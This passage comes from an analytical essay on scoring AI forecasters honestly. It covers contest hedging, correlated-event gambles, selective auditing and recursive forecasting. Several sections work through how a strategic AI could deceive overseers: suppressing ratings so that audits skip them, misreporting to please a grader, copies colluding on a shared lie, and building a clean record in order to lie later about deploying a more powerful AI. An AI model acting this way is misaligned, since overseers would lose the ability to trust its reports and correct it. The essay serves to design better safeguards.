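These chances are never negative and always add up to 1. A forecaster's report affects only its own Brier score in this formula, so it does best by reporting its credence. In the example with ten forecasters, the one who reports 71% now lowers its chance of winning from 10% to 9.999%.

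The drawback is that skill hardly affects who wins. If the other forecasters averaged a score of 0.21, a forecaster that knew the outcome for certain would score 0 but have only a 12.1% chance of winning. The team proves that for one question and two forecasters, under mild conditions, no other contest that rewards honesty picks the more accurate forecaster more often.

The organizer can hold a separate lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning then approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. But honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if learning about one event would not change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. Several questions about the same war would violate this condition.

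### Why a leader may hedge

Few contests use such lotteries. Many organizers simply add up the scores, assuming that honesty is the best strategy when there are enough questions. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) shows that this assumption can be wrong no matter how many questions there are. A forecaster that is far ahead can improve its chance of winning by reporting probabilities closer to 50% than it believes.

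In one case, a forecaster knows that each event has either a 90% or a 10% chance, while its rivals know nothing and always report 50%, which scores 0.25 on every question. If the informed forecaster reports honestly, it scores 0.01 when the likelier outcome occurs and 0.81 when it doesn't, so it wins if the less likely outcome occurs on fewer than 30% of the questions. If it reports 70% and 30% instead, it scores 0.09 and 0.49, and it wins if the less likely outcome occurs on fewer than 40% of them.

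With 32 questions, this hedging reduces its chance of losing from about 0.08% to less than 0.001%. The gain is tiny, but a forecaster that cared only about winning would do better by misstating its credence by 20 points on every question. Its expected Brier score would worsen from 0.09 to 0.13, and an observer would think the forecaster less informed than it is.

The team also found that a simple contest between two contestants encourages nearly honest reports if each is unsure how the other will answer, faces enough uncertainty about the scores, and doesn't expect either to finish far ahead. Each contestant's chance of winning then rises almost in proportion to its score, so the contestant does best by aiming for a good score. The leading bots in FutureEval are close enough in skill to meet the last condition, but there are far more than two of them.

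### Sharing out the prize money

Organizers can also reduce the incentive to gamble by paying more than one winner. Sempere and Lawsen argued in 2021 that Metaculus tournaments encouraged people to distort their probabilities to reach the few prize-winning places. *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, by Sylvain, reports that one person sometimes took more than 90% of the prize money under the rules at the time. Since March 2024, Metaculus has paid forecasters in proportion to the square of their total score, and those with negative totals receive nothing. In Sylvain's example, forecasters with totals of 1,200, 600 and 300 receive $762, $190 and $48 from a pool of $1,000.

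Basing prizes on the square of a forecaster's total score still rewards some risk. The expected square of the total equals the square of its average plus its variance, so a forecaster can raise its expected prize by making its total more variable. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes the scheme as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions.

Suppose a forecaster averages 10 points per question with a standard deviation of 40. Over 50 independent questions, its expected total is 500, and the expected square of its total is 330,000. Of that, 250,000 comes from the square of the expected total and 80,000, or 24%, comes from the variance. Over 300 questions, the variance contributes only 5%. This calculation leaves out the rule about negative totals and the effect on other people's shares. But if the questions all depend on one event, the variance grows as fast as the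 square of the expected total, so adding questions doesn't reduce the variance's contribution as a percentage.

### Betting every answer on one event

Paleka and colleagues describe a gamble that is possible when the answers to many questions depend on the same event. In September 2024, for example, the answers to many questions about American politics and economics in 2025 depended on the coming presidential election. An honest forecaster would estimate each probability under a Republican win and under a Democratic win, then average the two. A forecaster trying to come first might do better by assuming that one party was certain to win.

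Suppose each party has a 50% chance of winning, and each question has a 90% chance of resolving Yes under one party and a 10% chance under the other. An honest forecaster then reports 50% on every question. The gambler reports 90% or 10%, depending on which party it has bet on. The table gives their expected Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Strategy | If the bet is right | If the bet is wrong | Average |
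|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Everything on one party | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

The gambler does much worse on average but easily beats the honest forecaster half the time. When its bet is right, its record is well calibrated, since about 90% of the events it put at 90% happen, and an observer could not distinguish the gambler from a forecaster that could actually predict the election. Asking a thousand questions instead of a hundred wouldn't help, because there would still be only one election.

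A leaderboard can mislead observers even if nobody gambles on purpose. If developers enter many models with different biases, some will by chance be biased toward the actual outcome of the event that most affects the scores, and those models will probably rank highest. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current language models make such bets, since their answers are often inconsistent with each other.

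One recommendation is to test forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecasting dates as well as new questions, so that a single election affects only one of the tests. A gambler with a 50% chance of an excellent record in each period would have only a one in sixteen chance of four in a row. But if 160 systems gambled this way, about ten would achieve that, so an observer also needs to know how many systems took part.

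### Easy questions

A forecaster can also improve its average without misreporting anything, by answering easier questions. Suppose it answers 100 questions, gives an honest 98% on 90 of them, and gives an honest 50% on the other ten because it has no idea. If its credences are well calibrated, its expected Brier score is

(90 × 0.98 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.25)/100 = 0.043

A second forecaster answers only hard questions, and correctly sorts them into those with an 80% chance and those with a 20% chance. Its expected score is 0.16, nearly four times as bad as the first forecaster's, even though only the second knows anything about hard questions.

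Easy questions can also hide dishonesty, because misreports on the ten hard questions would barely change the first forecaster's average. Its accurate forecasts on the 90 easy questions would give little reason to trust its forecasts on the hard ones.

*An IRT forecasting model* points out that a forecaster's average Brier score depends on which events it chooses to forecast. It borrows a solution from educational testing, where a statistical model estimates question difficulty and test-takers' ability at the same time.

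#### A fixed set of questions

The simplest remedy is to make everyone answer the same questions. Where this isn't possible, an organizer can at least limit how many questions a forecaster skips. ForecastBench requires AI systems to answer 95% of the questions in a round and counts each missing answer as a forecast of 50%.

A fixed set can still consist mostly of easy questions. Dominus found that for half of ForecastBench's market questions, the market price was within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. Such questions help every forecaster equally, so they don't distort the ranking much, but they make the scores look impressive and leave fewer questions on which skill matters.

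The Brier score also gives some kinds of knowledge more weight than others. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set in which half the questions are coin tosses and the other half are about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster that predicted every rare event perfectly but knew nothing about the coin tosses would score 0.125. One that knew only the 5% base rate for the rare events but improved from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses would score about 0.10, which is better.

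The Brier score provides little protection against a forecaster that plays down rare disasters. If a system believes a disaster has a 5% chance of happening but reports 1%, it tells its users that the risk is a fifth of what it believes, yet its expected score worsens by only 0.04² = 0.0016.

#### Adjusting for difficulty

When forecasters answer different questions, an organizer can adjust their scores for difficulty. On market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. If the market also gave 98% on the 90 easy questions and 50% on the ten hard ones, the first forecaster's adjusted score would be zero. For questions without a market, the Forecasting Research Institute estimates difficulty from how well other forecasters did, allowing for differences in their skill.

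The institute tested several methods on simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. According to Dominus, the ranking by difficulty-adjusted score correlated with the true ranking at 0.91, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores.

The adjustment still doesn't make all questions equivalent. Dominus found that the average forecaster compares better with the market when the price is near 50% than when it is near 0 or 100%. The difference between the extremes was 0.035 Brier points, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. A forecaster that could choose its questions would therefore have a reason to choose uncertain ones. In the comparison between AI systems and superforecasters, correcting for this effect improved the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006.

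#### Scoring forecasters against their peers

Another method is to score each forecaster relative to others who answered the same question. Kilgour and Gerchak proposed a version in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004) that pays each forecaster its own proper score minus the average score of the others. Honesty remains the best strategy under this rule, as it does in Metaculus's head-to-head comparisons.

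Metaculus uses this method for its "Peer score", which is based on the logarithmic score. Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring* gives an example in which a forecaster has 600 Peer points, and 1,200 points on a scale that compares forecasts with always saying 50%. If Metaculus adds five questions as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, and everybody answers 99.9%, the forecaster's total on the second scale rises to about 1,700 but the Peer total stays at 600.

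A Peer score depends on who else takes part. A mediocre forecaster will have a positive score if most of its rivals are poor, and a developer who entered several bad bots would raise everyone else's scores, including that of the developer's own good bot. Forecasters can still gain by choosing which questions to answer. Metaculus gives zero for a skipped question, so someone who expects to do worse than the others on a question can avoid a negative score by skipping it.

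### Copying the market

When contestants can see a market price, they can get a good score by repeating it. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2025 that GPT-4.5, then the best model on ForecastBench's market questions, had mostly done this. Its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and 26 of the 122 matched exactly.

Copying a market price can be honest. A system that thinks the market is more accurate than its own estimate may adopt the price as its credence. But a system that has a credence of 60% and reports the market's 50% to be safe is misreporting. Both systems would submit the same forecast and receive the same score.

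Dominus calculated that a forecaster that only copied the prices it was shown would have scored 70.93 on ForecastBench in August 2026, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. A forecaster with no knowledge of its own could therefore beat a respectable-sounding score of 68. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 were significantly worse than the prices. None was clearly better after Dominus allowed for the number of entries tested, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

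Organizers can hide information that forecasters might copy. Metaculus, for example, hides its users' combined forecast for an initial period on many tournament questions. This doesn't work when a bot can look up the same question on a public market.

Foresight Arena instead scores agents against the market, so an agent that copies the market price gets zero on every question. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov record the price at the deadline and calculate an "Alpha Score", which is the market's Brier score minus the agent's. If the price is 60%, the agent says 80% and the event happens, its Alpha Score is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12.

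They tested five language models on about 350 questions each between January and April 2026. Three did slightly better than the market, but none of those leads was statistically significant. Grok 4.1 and GLM-4.7, the agents mentioned earlier whose forecasts tracked the market, did slightly worse than it, by 0.0015 and 0.0077 respectively.

The Alpha Score is strictly proper, so honest forecasts have the highest expected score. But a system that wants a reliably positive record has a reason to move its forecasts toward the price. Suppose the price is 50% and the system has a credence of 70%, which is right. An honest report has an expected Alpha Score of 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.18. A report of 60% has an expected score of 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.09. Moving halfway to the price reduces the system's expected lead by a quarter but halves the standard deviation. If customers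 look for a statistically significant lead, the less honest system will usually convince them sooner.

### When the answer affects whether anyone checks it

All of these remedies assume that the forecaster will be scored whatever it says. If its forecast affects the chance of being scored, a proper scoring rule may stop rewarding honesty.

Suppose an organization has time to check only some of an AI system's warnings and concentrates on the most alarming. Suppose also that the chance it scores a forecast equals the probability the system reported, and that the system receives its Brier score as a penalty only when the forecast is scored. If the system has a credence of 70% and reports it, its expected Brier score is 0.21, so its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.21 = 0.147. If it reports 0%, nobody checks and its penalty is zero, so its best strategy is never to warn anyone.

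The timing of outcomes can cause the same problem. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, a question that can resolve Yes early but No only at the end. If an early landing ended the scoring period, a forecaster could gain by starting near 100% and lowering its forecast later. Metaculus therefore averages scores over the whole planned period and assigns a score of zero to the time after an early resolution, so each day's weight is fixed in advance.

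#### An experiment with explanations

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied selective checking of the explanations that language models give for their answers, not of event forecasts. A model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. An auditor checks a rating by replacing that part of the input three times and measuring how often the answer changes. The penalty is the squared difference between the rating and that frequency.

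Because each check takes computing time, the auditor can check only some of the ratings. A natural policy is proportional auditing, which concentrates on the parts that the model rates as important. But three tests give only a rough estimate, so even an honest rating can receive a penalty. If replacing a part changes the answer half the time, an honest rating of 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.25/3 = 0.083 when the auditor checks it. The model can avoid the check, and therefore the penalty, by giving the part a rating of zero.

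The team used data from 4,000 test cases to calculate what a perfectly self-interested agent would do. Under proportional auditing, the agent reported 63.1% of the influences truthfully and gave the rest a rating of zero. When the chance of a check didn't depend on the rating, it reported all of them truthfully. When the auditor set aside 10% of the checks to spread evenly over all parts of the input, the agent was truthful about 98% of the time. The pattern was the same when either of two other proper scores replaced the Brier score.

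Rewarding the agent for each important part it reported did not solve the problem. The agent then exaggerated the importance of parts that had no influence, rating them at about 0.39.

The team also tested five commercial language models. When shown the expected payoff of each possible report, the models nearly always chose suppression under proportional auditing and honesty when checks didn't depend on the report. They followed the incentives much less when given only a description of the auditing policy. The experiment therefore shows that these models can act on such an incentive when given the payoffs, but not that they usually work it out for themselves.

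#### Why forecasts may need more random checks

A 10% share of independent checks might not be enough for forecasts, because an honest forecast of an uncertain event has a larger expected penalty than most honest ratings in that experiment. In the example of the alarming warnings, suppose the organization scores 10% of forecasts regardless of the reported probability and applies its usual policy to the rest. The system with a credence of 70% would have an expected penalty of about 0.15 if it reported 70%, but only 0.07 if it reported 0%. The independent share must be above about 23% for the honest report to have the lower penalty of the two. Even with an independent share of 50%, the system would minimize its expected penalty by reporting about 63% instead of 70%.

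If the organization knew how each report affected the chance of a check, it could correct for this by dividing each penalty by that chance, as Chen, Kash and colleagues do for forecasts that influence decisions. As in their method, every possible report must have some chance of being checked.

### Drawing the scored questions at random

A simpler method is to choose the questions to score without looking at the answers. If every forecast has the same chance of being scored, the forecaster cannot avoid a penalty by changing its report, and the proof that honesty is best holds again. A random draw also prevents the forecaster or its developer from selecting mostly easy questions for the record. If 90% of a system's forecasts are on easy questions, about 90% of a large random sample will be too, and the organizer can report the results for hard questions separately.

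The forecaster must also be unable to predict which questions the organizer will draw. A strategic system that knew which 100 of its 500 forecasts would count could report its real credences on those and false ones on the rest. The organizer should therefore draw the questions after the system has committed to all its answers. Foresight Arena's method of publishing coded forecasts before the deadline would let outsiders confirm that nobody changed an answer afterwards.

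Benchmark questions are often easy to recognize. Paleka and colleagues note that the questions ForecastBench generates from public data follow a few basic templates. A system that saw one could reasonably conclude that someone would score its answer. An ordinary user's question about a business decision would look quite different. To make scoring unpredictable, an organizer would have to draw from the questions people actually ask the system and record its answers as it gives them.

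Drawing questions at random doesn't remove the incentives that prizes create, and it doesn't make many questions about one election independent tests. It also doesn't hide a question's deadline. A system asked about the year 2050 can tell that nobody will score its answer soon.

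## Forecasts that resolve too late to be scored

Almost all the forecasts in AI systems' records resolved within weeks or months, but many of the forecasts people most want concern events years or decades away. According to Astral Codex Ten, this gap exists because neither researchers nor gamblers want to wait fifty years for a result. The one study of 25-year forecasts it mentions tested people, not AI systems.

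A system with a good short-range record might still forecast distant events badly. It might lack the skill, in which case its forecasts would be wrong but honest. Or it might have a good idea of what will happen but no incentive to say so. Questions usually state their deadlines, so a system can easily treat distant ones differently.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that the ideal test would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI system and then ask it to forecast them. This backtest would span decades of events and could measure long-range skill without the wait. It would be weaker evidence of honesty, because the system might detect that its forecasts would be scored.

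### More capable models can do worse at long range

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) studied long-range forecasting skill in simulated worlds. Their benchmark, FBSim, uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which players build empires. Software plays the games, so nobody has to wait for the outcomes. The researchers freeze a game at some turn, describe it in a written report, and ask a language model to forecast quantities such as a player's treasury or number of cities at several later points.

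For each quantity, the model gives the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of its forecast. The team grades these with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be at most x?" over every possible x. Lower scores are better.

The team ranked 28 models by general capability and by forecasting accuracy. The correlation between the two rankings was +0.67 at the shortest horizon, where more capable models tended to forecast better, but −0.42 at the longest, where they tended to forecast worse. The 95% interval for the second figure, −0.72 to −0.02, only just excludes zero.

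The more capable models lost most of their advantage on the 90% value. Quantities in the game often grow quickly and then collapse. For example, the treasury fell more than 40% from its peak in 91% of the games. More capable models tended to project the growth further, so they raised their 90% value.

Suppose one model gives 200 as its 90th percentile for a treasury and another gives 1,000. For this part of the score, the penalty is a tenth of the gap between the stated value and the outcome if the outcome is lower, and nine tenths if it is higher. If the treasury ends at 100, the first model's penalty is 10 and the second's is 90. If it ends at 1,000, the penalties are 720 and 0. If these are the only possible outcomes, the higher forecast is better only when the treasury has more than a 10% chance of ending at 1,000.

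Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public health intervention, with a correlation of −0.62. When growth was linear, more capable models did better (+0.61), even though the series had similar drops. In historical US measles data, the correlation fell from +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.41 for those twenty weeks ahead. The results suggest that what counts as long range depends on how quickly a process can change, but none measures accuracy over decades.

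More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the same Freeciv games, with a correlation of +0.45. But asking whether the treasury will exceed 150 may barely distinguish a model whose 90th-percentile forecast is 200 from one whose forecast is 1,000. A record built from yes-or-no questions, as on ForecastBench, could therefore favor a model that is worse at forecasting extremes.

Some of the errors might look like dishonesty. When asked directly about past hyperinflations, models recognized the crisis in 46 of 48 tests, yet more capable models still made worse price forecasts. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, wrote that a currency reform could stabilize them but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. Bad judgment is a more natural explanation than concealment because the model mentioned the possibility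 openly, though the study didn't test motives.

Training may contribute to the problem. The team compared versions of Llama 3.1 405B from before and after the training that turns a model into an assistant. On 63% of the simulated epidemics that collapsed, the assistant version scored at least ten times worse. Such training typically rewards answers that people rate highly, but it also changes much else, so the comparison can't show whether those rewards were responsible.

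### Rewards that arrive before the outcome

Arun illustrates the lack of incentive with an invented model called Requiem, which makes excellent forecasts up to a month ahead. In August 2032, its users ask about the presidential election in November. Requiem gives a more polished and compelling answer than usual, but events soon diverge from its reasoning, even on points where its short-range skill should have helped.

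Requiem's training explains this. The developers always rewarded Requiem shortly after it answered, so they could use real outcomes only for questions that resolved within about a month. For longer-range questions, they used a second model's immediate judgment of the answer's quality. Requiem therefore learned to answer short-range questions accurately, but on long-range questions it learned to give answers that the second model would rate highly.

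Suppose Requiem's actual estimate of a candidate's chance of winning is 60%, but the grader prefers confident answers. Reporting 90% adds 0.3² = 0.09 to Requiem's expected Brier score if the question will be scored by its outcome, but carries no penalty if only the grader will judge the answer.

### A chain of short forecasts

In April 2026, the same post by Arun proposed a remedy called recursive forecasting. Developers ask the model to predict its own next forecast and reward it when that forecast arrives. Only the last forecast in the chain is about the election itself. The dates in the table come from the post, but the forecasts and the candidate's win are invented.

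| Date | What the model predicts | Forecast | What happens next | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Its forecast on September 7 | 60% | It says 55% | 0.0025 |
| September 7 | Its forecast on October 7 | 55% | It says 70% | 0.0225 |
| October 7 | Whether the candidate will win | 70% | The candidate wins | 0.09 |

The argument for honesty works backwards from the election. In October, the model will be scored on the outcome, so its best report is its credence. In September, its best report is the average of the forecasts it might give in October. If new polls seem equally likely to it to move its forecast to 70% or 40%, that average is 55%, which is also its current credence that the candidate will win. The same reasoning applies in August, so each forecast should equal the model's credence at the time, even though every reward arrives within a month.

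The method resembles temporal difference learning, an established training technique that adjusts each estimate toward the next one. That technique usually improves a model's estimates, whereas Arun mainly wants to draw out knowledge the model already has. Explaining the rewards to the model might therefore work even before any training.

The post reports no experiment, and the argument depends on several conditions. The last forecast must be scored on the real outcome. Otherwise, the model could say 50% at every step and get a perfect score for predicting its own later forecasts. The model must also believe that the developers will carry out the whole plan, which is a demanding condition for a question about 2050.

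#### Who controls the final reward

A model's forecasts may be unreliable if it expects someone else to control the last reward. Suppose developers ask whether AI systems will seize control from people. If the model expects those systems to control its reward afterwards, it will say whatever it thinks they would reward. Arun recommends using the method mainly for events that resolve well before any takeover. Events that resolve just before one aren't early enough, because the last forecaster could still expect the new controllers to reward it soon afterwards.

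The outcome can also be measured wrongly. In another of the post's examples, developers ask which technique will best detect misaligned AI systems, and they test the techniques on models they have deliberately made misaligned. To score well, a forecaster should name the technique that will do best on those models, even if it expects that technique to miss real misalignment.

Arun also warns against training another model to get favorable forecasts, because that model might learn to tamper with the measurements the forecasts depend on. Self-fulfilling forecasts also remain a problem, as they are under ordinary scoring.

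#### Small biases that add up

Suppose the model has a slight preference for optimistic answers, enough to move its report two percentage points above whatever would score best. If it were scored directly on the outcome, its report would be two points too high. In a chain, the last forecast is two points too high, the model anticipates that when making the one before it and adds two more, and so on. With one forecast a year for twenty years, the first would be 40 points too high, turning a credence of 30% into a report of 70%. Arun calculates that the bias grows linearly like this under the Brier score, but exponentially under the logarithmic score.

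The chain also makes this kind of bias easier to find, because the forecasts would fall by an average of two points a year, while honest forecasts should show no predictable drift. If forecasts typically moved by ten points in a year, an average fall of two points across 100 independent questions would be two standard errors below zero. Developers could notice the bias after one year, and Arun expects training to correct it.

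A constant distortion would be harder to detect. If every forecast in the chain were 20 points too high, each would agree with the next on average, and the error would appear only at the end. A model optimizing only for its next reward would have no reason to inflate the last forecast, because doing so would lower its expected score by 0.04. But a model with a long-term goal might accept that loss, and recursive forecasting isn't designed for such a model. Until the final outcome is known, the chain's scores show only that the model can predict its own later forecasts.

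### Predicting other forecasters

Other methods don't use the outcome at all. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed splitting forecasters into groups and scoring each person on how well they predict the other group's median forecast. If forecasters expect each other to work hard and report what they believe, their best strategy is to do the same. In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend the method for long-range risks, where feedback on accuracy is slow.

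Other strategies can be just as stable. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, with a prize if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, or all say 500 million after careful research. In either case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the research, their best chance of matching her is to do it too.

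The method can also penalize a forecaster for knowing more than others. Suppose she has read an obscure report that raises her credence from 50% to 80%, and she expects the other group to say 50%. Answering 80% honestly would incur a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09, while answering 50% would incur none. The team's solution is to use large groups whose members share information. If each of 50 people on the other side has an independent 10% chance of finding the report, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%.

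To test reciprocal scoring, the team asked 1,284 people ten questions on topics such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One randomly chosen group could win prizes for forecasts close to the actual outcomes, and another for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters. A third group could win prizes only by lottery.

The two groups with accuracy prizes made about equally accurate central estimates, and both did better than the lottery group. When the team compared all five percentiles people gave per question, the group scored on outcomes did slightly better. The questions resolved within four weeks so that the researchers could check them. The experiment shows that predicting good forecasters' estimates can motivate people about as well as predicting events, but it doesn't show that this holds over decades.

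In the summer of 2020, the team used the method to compare policies against Covid-19. Two groups of experienced forecasters, who could not communicate with each other, ranked the policies' likely effects very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, their combined median forecast of American deaths was too low for 2020 and badly wrong for 2021. They forecast 280,000 deaths in 2020, when there were almost 379,000, and about 110,000 in 2021, when there were nearly 317,000 in the first nine months.

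In an anonymous survey about their honesty, seven of the 19 participants who completed it said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. They estimated the average difference at about 15%. These experienced forecasters had no obvious reason to deceive anyone, so a system with an outside stake might report forecasts further from its actual beliefs.

### Markets that settle themselves

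Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, score forecasts against the last one in a sequence instead of the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts, and give their own. After each forecast, a random draw decides whether the market ends. When it ends, the organizer pays the last few forecasters a flat fee and pays each of the others for how much they improved on the previous forecast, as measured against the final one.

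If r is the final forecast, q a forecaster's report, and q₀ the report before it, the payment is

r × ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

Suppose a forecaster raises the market's forecast from 50% to 70%. The forecaster earns 0.17 if the market ends at 80% and loses 0.17 if it ends at 40%.

Simply paying forecasters for agreeing with the final forecast would encourage two kinds of misreporting. If the final forecaster sees a report, the person who made it may exaggerate to push the final forecast toward certainty, because confident forecasts that roughly agree earn more than uncertain ones that match exactly. If the final forecaster doesn't see it, that person may shift the report toward what everyone already believed. The proposed solution is to put enough people with independent information between each paid forecaster and the end of the sequence. Their information then outweighs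 any one report, and the final forecast becomes a reasonable substitute for the truth.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that each forecaster then does best by being honest, provided the others are honest too. If everyone repeats the same number, they all earn zero because nobody improves on anyone else. The proof assumes that forecasters start from the same beliefs and that their private information is independent given the outcome. The team calls for experiments to test whether the market works in practice.

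An ordinary market that pays traders according to its own last price wouldn't have the same protection. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) compares such a market to a bubble, because nothing ties the price to any underlying value. It describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which researchers settled at its final prices because the replications took too long. The prices had been fairly accurate, but the traders had expected to be paid based on the real results, so this isn't evidence that a market would be accurate if traders knew it would settle at its own prices.

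### Answers that are surprisingly common

In Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. An answer earns points if it is more common than people predicted. If 40% of respondents answer Yes but everyone predicted 30%, a Yes earns ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29 and a No earns ln(0.6/0.7) = −0.15. People also earn more for accurate predictions.

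The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who believes Yes will usually give a higher estimate of how common Yes is than someone who believes No. Each person therefore expects their real opinion to be more common than others predict, which makes it the best answer to give.

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (August 2026), Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy used this score to train language models. They wanted to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to adapt answers to a user's opinions. For each true-or-false question, they sampled 64 responses from one model and treated each as a separate respondent. The training never used the correct answers.

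In the main model, SmolLM3-3B, the share of answers that changed when a user expressed an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Three of the four other trained models showed no significant improvement on the same questions.

The theory of truth serum may not explain the improvement. Rewarding the predictions but not the answers reduced sycophancy almost as much, and the team could not explain why. A variant of truth serum with a stronger guarantee of honesty in small groups produced no significant reduction. The experiment used factual questions, so it is also unclear whether the method would work for probabilities of distant events.

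### When the other respondents are copies

All three methods become much weaker if the respondents are copies of one AI model. Suppose the copies believe that an event has a 20% chance of happening by 2045, but share a goal that is easier to achieve if people think the event is unlikely. They all report 5%. Scoring on the outcome would add 0.15² = 0.0225 to each copy's expected Brier score. Reciprocal scoring would give each copy a perfect score, because every report matches the median.

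A self-resolving market could even reward a lie shared by copies of an AI system. Suppose the market opened at 20% and all the copies believed that figure. The first copy to say 5% would earn 0.09 if the last copy also said 5%, and the rest would earn nothing for repeating it. If all the copies had honestly stayed at 20%, none would have earned anything.

Truth serum gives no reward for a unanimous answer that everyone correctly predicted, so copies gain nothing by all giving the same false answer. But if they already agree, honesty would earn them nothing either. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that the score also can't distinguish a group that tells the truth from one in which everyone gives the opposite of their real answer. They rely on the fact that ordinary models start out mostly truthful, but that is in doubt for a strategic system.

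The copies don't have to communicate to do this. They have the same training and may have the same goals, so each can work out what the others are likely to say. Even entirely honest copies share mistakes. A thousand samples from one model may provide little more independent information than one sample, so the market's assumption fails and the copies' agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

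Using models from different developers, or mixing them with people, should help. Organizers can also hide who is in each group, which Karger and colleagues recommend to prevent friends from coordinating. But models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes, and different models could share a preference about the answer.

The organizer can get stronger protection by including respondents they already trust. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest placing trusted forecasters at the end of the market, so that everyone before them has a reason to predict what an honest person would say. Anna has the same role in the pandemic example. Scores on short-range questions can't establish that these forecasters are honest about distant events, so the organizer needs some other reason to believe it.

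## Building credibility on small questions to exploit it on a large one

A strategic forecaster may answer small questions honestly because it plans to lie about a large one. Suppose an AI system makes forecasts for a government. Most of the questions it gets are about things like next month's inflation, but it expects ministers to ask one day whether a more powerful AI system would be safe to deploy. It wants them to deploy it, whatever the risk.

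Suppose a lie on a small question gains the system 1 unit of whatever it values, and its users have a 5% chance of catching the lie. If they catch it, they will stop listening, and the system will lose the chance to tell a lie worth 100 units on the large question. (These numbers are invented.) Lying now would gain the system 1 unit but lose it an expected 0.05 × 100 = 5, so it tells the truth and gives the same answers as an equally skilled honest system would.

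If the large question were worth only 10, the expected loss from lying now would be 0.5, and the system would lie. The threshold is a prize of 20, however many small questions come first. With a smaller prize, a system that lies every time can never expect to gain more than 20 in total, so it never has enough to lose to make honesty the better choice.

The table compares three systems that an observer initially thinks equally likely. It shows what the observer should believe after 50 small questions without catching a lie.

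| Type of system | Before | Chance of a clean record | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.33 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Strategic, later prize of 10 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Strategic, later prize of 100 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.48 |

The clean record makes it very unlikely that the system is the one with the small prize, but it doesn't help distinguish the honest system from the one with the most to gain by lying later. In the earlier example with four types of forecaster, strategic systems that distorted scored forecasts hurt their own records. Here the later prize removes their reason to distort those forecasts. As that prize grows, strategic systems produce cleaner early records, so a clean record becomes weaker evidence of honesty.

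Building credibility this way makes sense only if the system thinks the large question is likely enough to come. If it put the chance at one in ten, the prize of 100 would be worth only 10 in expectation, and the system would lie on the small questions.

### When it pays to cash in a reputation

Economists have studied this problem in people for decades. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. In the model, only actions can demonstrate reliability, so people become credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. The theory also describes when they benefit from exploiting the reputation they have built.

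In a two-round example with invented numbers, an adviser knows which way the bet in each round will go. His client can stake $1 on his advice in the first round and $10 in the second, or decline to bet. She wins the stake if the advice is good and loses it if the advice is bad. The adviser is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains whatever she loses. She thinks there is a 60% chance that he is a friend.

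In the last round, an enemy has no reputation left to protect, so he lies. The client should therefore bet only if she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that she is dealing with a friend.

In the first round, an enemy who lies gains $1, but the client then knows he is an enemy and ignores him. An enemy who tells the truth loses $1 but can gain $10 in the second round, for a net gain of $9. He therefore tells the truth, as a friend would. The client still thinks there is a 60% chance that he is a friend, so she stakes $10 and expects to win 0.6 × $10 − 0.4 × $10 = $2. She learned nothing about him from the first round, so her trust is reasonable but rests entirely on her original opinion.

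If the second stake were also $1, an enemy who waited would only break even, so he would lie at once. Good advice in the first round would then prove that the adviser was a friend. The enemy waits only if the second stake is more than twice the first.

A more suspicious client learns more from the same record. Suppose she initially thinks there is only a 40% chance that the adviser is a friend. If enemies always told the truth in the first round, good advice would leave her estimate at 40% and she would refuse the second bet, so an enemy would gain nothing by waiting to lie. If enemies always lied in the first round, good advice would prove that the adviser was a friend, and an enemy could exploit that by telling the truth.

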